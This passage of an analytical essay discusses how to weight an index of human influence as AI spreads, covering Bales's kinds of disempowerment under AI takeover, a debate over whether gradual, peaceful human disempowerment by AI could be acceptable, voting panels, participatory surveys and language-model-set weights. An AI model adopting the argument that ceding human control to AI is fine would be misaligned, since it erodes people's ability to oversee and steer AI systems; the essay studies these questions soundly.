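Like many other adoption figures, the 26% figure doesn't separate uses of AI that add to people's power from uses that reduce it. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell the two apart as an open research question. The question seems partly causal and partly evaluative.

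Observation and tests could largely settle the causal part, which is whether people could notice and correct a bad result. If a researcher who lets Claude run experiments could still explain why one failed, Claude has probably added to the researcher's power. If nobody on the team could tell a sound experiment from a flawed one, the team depends on Claude, even if its members think otherwise.

The value judgment is about which parts of the work are worth controlling. A scientist who enjoys choosing the questions may be glad to give up routine laboratory work. Another may see careful experimental work as the core of science and feel that without it only administration is left. A higher share of AI-led work would be a gain in influence for the first scientist and a loss for the second. They would therefore disagree about the direction of the indicator, which is more serious than disagreeing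 about its size.

An index maker could avoid much of this by splitting the indicator into AI-led work that people can explain and reverse and AI-led work that they can't. Nearly everyone would count growth in the second part as a loss of influence. The first part could get a small weight, or none, until people agreed on whether its growth was a gain or a loss.

### Personal autonomy and collective steering

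People can have plenty of control over their own lives and little over the direction of their society. Bales distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment that an AI takeover might cause:

- domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people;
- incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build good lives, for example by finding food, shelter and friends;
- disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

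Humanity can lose one kind of control without losing another. In Bales's terms, humanity isn't disenfranchised under a human dictator, because a human still decides where society goes, but nearly everyone may be dominated. A society with generous AI-run services might be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Kulveit and colleagues give a partial parallel from the present. Many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with new tools for making art and sharing knowledge, yet they have become marginal within modern states.

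Bales mostly sets aside how bad each kind would be, so the distinction doesn't provide weights, but it does show which weights would depend on that judgment. Someone who worries most about incapacitation would give more weight to the economy, where people earn a living, and culture, where they form relationships. Someone who worries most about disenfranchisement would give more weight to the state and to major corporate decisions within the economy. Someone concerned about domination would look for indicators of surveillance, courts and control of the security forces.

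With 40% of the weight on the economy, 20% on the state and 40% on culture, Society A scores 64 and Society B 55. If the state gets 60%, the economy 25% and culture 15%, B scores 64.5 and A 53. The first set of weights might suit a defender of personal autonomy, and the second a defender of collective steering. (How much inequality between people should count is a separate choice, as in Heitzig and Potham's formula.)

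A causal argument could bring the two sides closer. Personal autonomy may depend on collective steering, because people without a say in the law can lose their property or privacy whenever it changes. A defender of autonomy who believes this should give collective steering more weight, to protect autonomy. But someone who values collective steering for its own sake would give it even more weight, and would not accept comfortable private lives as a substitute.

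### Whether influence matters beyond welfare

A more radical view is that human influence has no value apart from its effect on welfare. Matthew Barnett raised this possibility on 30 January 2025, in a comment on a forum post of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He argued that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view, and compared it to what happened to aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution. They lost much of their power as a class but didn't necessarily become worse off, because the economy grew. Most other people benefited. Barnett suggested that people and AI systems could likewise trade to their mutual benefit, and that AI systems might have interests that deserve moral consideration too.

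David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, uses the same history as a warning in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the enormous new wealth. Barnett and Duvenaud could agree about the history, since Barnett asks whether the aristocrats were worse off, while Duvenaud asks why they couldn't keep their position.

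If only welfare matters, the weight on each domain depends entirely on how much human control over it causes people's welfare to be protected. In the discussion under the post, someone asked what people could offer AI systems that did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people could live off property, as retired people do today, and that the law could protect them from far more powerful AI systems, as it now protects each person from the rest of society. On this view, control over courts and property law should get most of the weight, and influence over music or fiction should get very little unless it helps keep those laws in place.

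Critics in the discussion doubted that the law would keep protecting people. One asked whether chimpanzees could have used a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitat. The aristocrats also lost power to other people, who needed the same food and air, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy. If the critics are right, even someone who cares only about welfare should put a lot of weight on influence, including economic influence, because legal protection may depend on it.

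Whether the interests of AI systems count morally would not change the weights. If they do count, a fall in human influence might be good on balance, but it would still be a fall. Researchers can measure human influence accurately without assuming that more is always better, just as census takers can count a population without assuming that it should grow.

### How a value-laden measure can still be reasoned

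In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova answers the charge that the study of wellbeing can't be objective. Some people would draw a similar conclusion from these disputes, that an index of human influence can only express its makers' opinions. Alexandrova calls a hypothesis a mixed claim if it states a causal or statistical relationship and at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgment. For example, researchers can test "unemployment lowers wellbeing" with data, but they first need a view of what it means for someone's life to go well.

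"AI adoption reduces human influence" is also a mixed claim. A researcher could try to remove the values by studying only voter turnout and labour's share of income, but the findings would answer the original question only if someone judged these to be good signs of influence. A researcher could also publish only conditional statements, such as "if the state counts for half, influence has fallen by four points". These are useful, but someone still has to choose which conditions are worth reporting.

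Alexandrova worries that researchers may impose their values on others, or fail to notice that they are relying on values at all. To avoid this, she proposes that researchers first find and state the value judgments in their measures, then check whether their conclusions stay the same when people disagree about those judgments. If the conclusions change, she says, researchers should consult the people concerned.

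The first step would require an index maker to explain the weights as well as publish them. The maker could state which part of each weight rests on a causal claim, give the evidence for that claim, and name the value judgments behind the rest. For the state, this might read: "We give the state 40% because controlling it helps people regain control of the economy, and because we value self-government for its own sake." A critic could then dispute the causal claim without rejecting the values, or the other way round.

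The second step separates claims that depend on the disputes from claims that don't. In the earlier example, a society loses 20 points on the economy and gains 5 on the state. The index falls by 7 points with the weights suited to personal autonomy and by 2 with those suited to collective steering, so the two sides can agree that human influence has declined.

They can't agree on whether Society A or Society B has more human influence, because their weights rank the two in opposite orders. More data about the societies' present scores wouldn't change that. Alexandrova's third step applies to this comparison, so the index maker should consult the people whose influence the index measures before publishing a ranking.

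## Who has the standing to decide, and how to combine people who disagree

The people whose influence an index measures have a strong claim to help set its weights, but governments, AI companies and researchers may want a say too. Each group knows something useful and could gain from particular weights.

| | Knows most about | Could gain from | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | How much work and how many decisions their systems handle | A high score, which weakens the case for regulation | Investors, customers and regulators |
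| Governments | How laws, courts and agencies work in practice | A high score for their own country | Voters, where elections are free |
| Independent researchers | Methods and evidence from many countries | An index that attracts attention and funding | Funders, employers and other researchers |
| People affected | What it is like to have a say or lose it | More weight on the kinds of influence they rely on | Nobody, unless they represent others |

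Knowledge gives people standing to judge the causal part of a weight. A lawyer who has watched judges use AI advice may know whether control of the courts helps people regain control of companies. But the lawyer has no better claim than a bus driver to decide how much self-government is worth for its own sake. The people with the best claim to decide that are those who have to live with the result, which is nearly everyone.

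The affected people aren't neutral either. A factory worker may want more weight on the economy because losing influence at work would hurt, but that is an interest in the influence itself, which the index is supposed to measure. A minister who wants more weight on the economy because it makes the country look better is interested only in the score. The minister's interest is the conflict that should worry an index maker.

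AI companies have the same conflict. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's figures, the company scored 42 if participation counted most and 95 if the ability to take back control counted most. Its managers might sincerely prefer the second weighting, but outsiders couldn't easily tell whether they would still prefer it if it gave the lower score. Researchers who are independent of companies and governments may still depend on a funder who expects alarming or reassuring results.

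### Should the measured parties have a vote?

Companies and governments are worth including on a panel because some of the data exist only in their records, and because they can point out mistakes before publication. They would also find it harder to dismiss an index they had helped design. The planned panel for the AI Power Disparity Index includes both.

The main reason not to let governments set the weights for an index that scores their own societies is that they can usually guess their scores. Suppose the governments of the three invented societies each send a representative who wants the highest possible score for their own country. A's representative puts all the weight on the economy, and B's puts it all on the state. C scores 60 on both and 58 on culture, so its representative splits the weight between the economy and the state. The average is 50% for the economy, 50% for the state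 and nothing for culture, and all three societies score exactly 60. The opposing interests cancel out, but the index no longer distinguishes between the societies, and it ignores culture because no government had a reason to give it weight.

A panel could avoid this by letting the measured parties supply data and comment on drafts without voting on the weights. It could also settle the weights before anyone calculates the scores, and publish each member's weights and funding. Someone would still have to choose the voting members, and that choice can decide the result.

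### Three panellists who disagree

Suppose a panel has three members. Each gives 60% of the weight to one domain and 20% to each of the others.

| | Economy | State | Culture | Society A | Society B | Society C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy panellist | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **68** | 53 | 59.6 |
| State panellist | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 52 | **65** | 59.6 |
| Culture panellist | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | **60** | 57 | 58.8 |
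| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | **60** | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Average if the state panellist exaggerates | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 56 | **61.7** | 59.5 |

The average is equal weights, which none of them wanted. Three people who all wanted equal weights would produce the same average, so a reader who sees only the average can't tell whether the panel agreed.

Averaging also gives panellists a reason to exaggerate. In the last row, the state panellist claims to want all the weight on the state, and B moves from last place to first. The other two could exaggerate in return, which would restore equal weights but leave a record of opinions that nobody holds. The organisers could also put B first without any dishonesty by adding a second member who shares the state panellist's views. The average would then be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and B would lead A by 60 to 58.

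Medians are harder for one person to manipulate. The median weight for each domain is 0.2, because only one panellist in three gives it more. The medians add up to 0.6, so the analyst has to scale them up to total 1, which again gives equal weights. This time the state panellist's exaggeration doesn't affect the result, because the median for every domain is still 0.2.

The weakness of medians is that a bare majority can get everything it wants. If two of the three members were state panellists, the medians would be exactly their weights, and the third member's weights would have no effect. Medians can also hide the views of a large minority. If three people out of five give culture no weight and the other two give it 40%, its median weight is zero, while its average is 16%.

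The panel could instead vote on the order of the societies, but a vote may not produce an order at all. Take three new societies with these scores:

| | Economy | State | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society E | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Society F | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| Society G | 20 | 50 | 80 |

The economy panellist ranks them E, F, G. The state panellist ranks them F, G, E, and the culture panellist G, E, F. Two of the three panellists put E above F, two put F above G, and two put G above E. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case.

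Greco and colleagues cite Arrow's theorem as their reason for not merging the ratings of Better Life Index users into one set of weights. The theorem is about rankings, though, and averaging weights avoids the cycle, since E, F and G tie at 50. But the analyst then has to accept each panellist's numbers as given, including the exaggerated ones.

Publishing a separate result for each group avoids the need for a combined one. Readers would see that A comes first for two panellists and B for one, and they would also see where the panel agrees. If a society's economy score falls from 70 to 50 and its state score rises from 70 to 75, its index drops by 11 points for the economy panellist, 1 for the state panellist and 3 for the culture panellist, so all three can say that people have lost influence.

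Separate results hide disagreement within each group and how many people each group represents. They also let the organisers influence the outcome through how they define the groups. If factory workers and office workers appear as two groups with similar views, a reader who counts groups will count those views twice. Separate results are still worth having, because in Kovacic's rural poverty panel an average would have hidden how far the Chinese experts differed from everyone else.

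### When communities set the weights

People who measure poverty have more experience of asking those affected. In El Salvador, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the organisation TECHO held 23 focus groups in which people living in poverty explained what it meant to them. *Defining MPI Dimensions through Participation* (Moreno, 2017) describes the aim as choosing the dimensions of a national poverty measure, which is a different task from weighting them. Later UNDP guidance on participatory local poverty indices includes a step for defining the weights (UNDP, 2026).

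Cannings, Hutton and colleagues (2025), in *Where and Whom You Collect Weightings from Matters…*, collected weights from 126 people in eight communities in the Volta Delta in Ghana. Each person divided ten sticks among the basic needs in each of four groups, then divided ten among the groups themselves, according to their importance for a "good life". Pictures let people who couldn't read take part. Someone who gave employment three of the ten sticks within the financial group, and gave that group five of ten overall, put 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the total weight on employment.

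Eight district planning officers did the same exercise, but the researchers asked them to judge what mattered to their communities. Compared with the villagers, the planners gave less weight to employment and access to a bank, and more to drinking water, latrines and cooperative membership. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to be wary of letting officials speak for the public, even when they try to do it faithfully.

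The researchers then applied the weights to an earlier survey of 1,364 households, counting a household as deprived if it lacked at least half of the weighted needs. Compared with equal weights for the four groups, the planners' weights lowered the share of deprived households by 5.0 percentage points and the villagers' weights lowered it by 12.7. One large reason was that 86% of households belonged to no cooperative, and membership mattered less to the villagers. The share fell even though no household had become better off, so asking the people affected can make a problem look smaller. A government might welcome participation for that reason.

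The weights also depend on who takes part. Men and women gave similar weights to everything except education, but people in farming and fishing villages put more weight on work and banks than people near towns, who cared more about being close to a hospital. In fishing communities, 43% of households counted as deprived under the communities' own weights and 49% under the weights from communities near towns. The weights for an index of human influence might differ in a similar way between people whose jobs AI has replaced and those whose jobs it hasn't.

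Cannings and colleagues report several limits of the exercise. Local politicians and committee members chose most of the participants, and in one remote village the men they picked included several who had travelled to the capital. Some people may have stressed services they hoped to get, because they knew the researchers were in contact with officials. Everyone placed their sticks in front of the others, although only 15% of later rounds copied the first person's answer. The participants also had no say in the list of needs. An index of human influence could easily require secret answers and random selection, which would solve some of these problems.

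A larger survey shows how easily organisers can mistake a convenient answer for agreement. *The relative importance of key life domains for people with disability* (Badji, Petrie and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from or on behalf of 1,140 participants in Australia's disability insurance scheme. The survey first asked whether eight areas of life were equally important, and 679 people said yes, which let them skip ranking the areas. Taken literally, that is a clear majority for equal weights, but 335 of the 679 had given conflicting answers when they rated related items elsewhere in the survey.

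After this adjustment, health, home and daily living came first, and work came last. "Choice and control", the area closest to human influence, was in the middle. In more than half of cases, however, a family member or other supporter answered, based on their own understanding of the participant's life. That may be the only way to include some people, but the people with the best claim to decide often did not answer for themselves.

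### Weights from language models

Panels and surveys are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried asking language models instead. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), four models scored twelve countries in a few hours for about $15. The paper recommends using models for a first pass, but not as a replacement for experts where accountability matters.

Some language models come fairly close to experts' weights. Memduhoğlu, Fulman and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as virtual experts?*, asked six models to weight 14 criteria for siting a solar power plant and compared the answers with those of ten regional experts. With the best set-up, the correlation with the experts' consensus was 0.838, close to the usual level of agreement between experts. The models gave too little weight to the shape of the land and too much to nearby infrastructure.

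Two sets of weights can be highly correlated and still imply different trade-offs. Weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 correlate almost perfectly with weights of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, but one point of the economy makes up for 2.5 points of culture under the first set and less than 1.2 under the second.

The person who writes a language model's instructions can also change the weights. Deniz (2026), in *LLMs-Based Weighting for MCDM*, asked ChatGPT to weight the six parts of the World Bank's Logistics Performance Index, which officially count equally. Infrastructure got 19% of the weight when ChatGPT answered a series of questions as a supply chain director, and 8% when it answered the same questions as an academic. When Deniz included an example set of weights from an earlier study, the academic's weights stayed within two percentage points of the example on every part. An organiser could therefore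 choose a role or an example that produces the weights they want, then present them as the output of a neutral machine.

Human experts aren't a perfect standard either. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, trained groups of law students to compare criteria in pairs and still had to discard 12 of their 20 sets of answers as invalid or inconsistent. Four small language models matched the students' final decisions 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. Agreement on a decision is weaker evidence than agreement on weights, because quite different weights can lead to the same decision.

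Simulating the public is harder. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) repeated six published studies in which people had chosen between options with several attributes, such as candidates or climate agreements. Five models each simulated the original participants, using their personal details and the same sets of options. The models reproduced how often people chose each attribute and usually got the direction of its effect right. They often got the size of the effect wrong, did worse on differences between groups, and never met the researchers' standard for matching individual choices. Results also varied between models.

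Setting the weights requires knowing the size of each effect. The direction is already known, since more influence in any domain should raise the index. Suppose a survey of real people gives effects of 0.02 for the economy, 0.04 for the state and 0.02 for culture, while a simulation gives 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02. The simulation's directions are all correct, but it puts half the weight on the economy instead of the state, so A beats B by 10 points instead of losing by 7.5.

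The models in that study, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the models may have been trained on the published results, which would have made the test easier than a survey on a new subject like human influence.

Simulated people also tend to resemble stereotypes. Smith (2026), writing for the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, reported in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that synthetic surveys were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Smith's companion piece, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that they exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews earlier studies that also found too little variety among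 simulated respondents. A panel that relied on simulated respondents might conclude that all trade unionists want more weight on the economy, and miss those who care most about the courts.

Better models could fix these errors, but that would not give AI standing to decide. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may one day imitate people's answers more accurately, but says the point of polling is that "we ask real people about their views". The argument is even stronger for an index of human influence, because deciding what counts as human influence is also a kind of influence that people can lose. If an AI system set the weights, a country could score well partly because people had handed over the decision about what a good score means. The company that trained the system would also have an interest in the result.

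AI can still help people decide. An index maker could run a survey on simulated people for a rough idea of the results before paying for real respondents, which Hung and colleagues consider a reasonable use. Models could also point out where a panellist's answers conflict. To avoid anchoring, the panel should write down its own weights before it sees any that a model suggests. Otherwise its members might approve the suggested weights with small changes and believe they had chosen them.

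### Revising the weights

Even well-chosen weights can go out of date. Control of the security forces may protect people more once AI could replace soldiers, and a new generation may care more about culture. Updating the weights accounts for such changes but can create or erase a trend, while keeping them fixed makes the years comparable.

Suppose Society A's economy score falls from 80 to 70, while its state and culture scores stay at 40 and 60. In the second year, a new panel replaces equal weights with 50% on the economy and 25% on each of the others.

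| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights in both years | 60 | 56.7 | −3.3 |
| New weights in both years | 65 | 60 | −5 |
| Old weights in year 1, new weights in year 2 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The index shows a loss of influence under either set of weights, but the loss disappears when the index maker switches from one set to the other. If no score had changed, the switch would have raised the index from 60 to 65.

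The index maker can fix this by recalculating past years with the new weights, as in the second row. It should also keep publishing the old series for a few years, so that readers can see how much of any difference comes from the weights. Recalculating is harder when a revision adds indicators, because the data for earlier years may not exist. The index maker can then calculate at least one year with both the old and new methods and warn readers not to compare scores across the break.

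Recalculation removes the artificial jump, but it doesn't stop anyone from choosing weights for the trend they produce. In the earlier example, the society's economy score fell from 70 to 50, its state score rose from 70 to 75, and its culture score stayed at 70. With 10% of the weight on the economy, 60% on the state and 30% on culture, its index rises from 70 to 71. Recalculating the first year changes nothing, because all three scores were 70 that year. A government that could call for a revision at any time might wait until new weights would show the trend it wanted.

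Fixed revision dates, perhaps every five years, would make this harder. The panel could also give separate reasons for changing the causal part of a weight and the value part. New evidence about how people regain control would justify changing the causal part. Changes to the value part need more caution, because people may value a form of influence less after losing it. Before lowering a weight because people value that influence less, the panel could ask both those who still have it and those who have lost it how much it matters to them, and publish both groups' answers.
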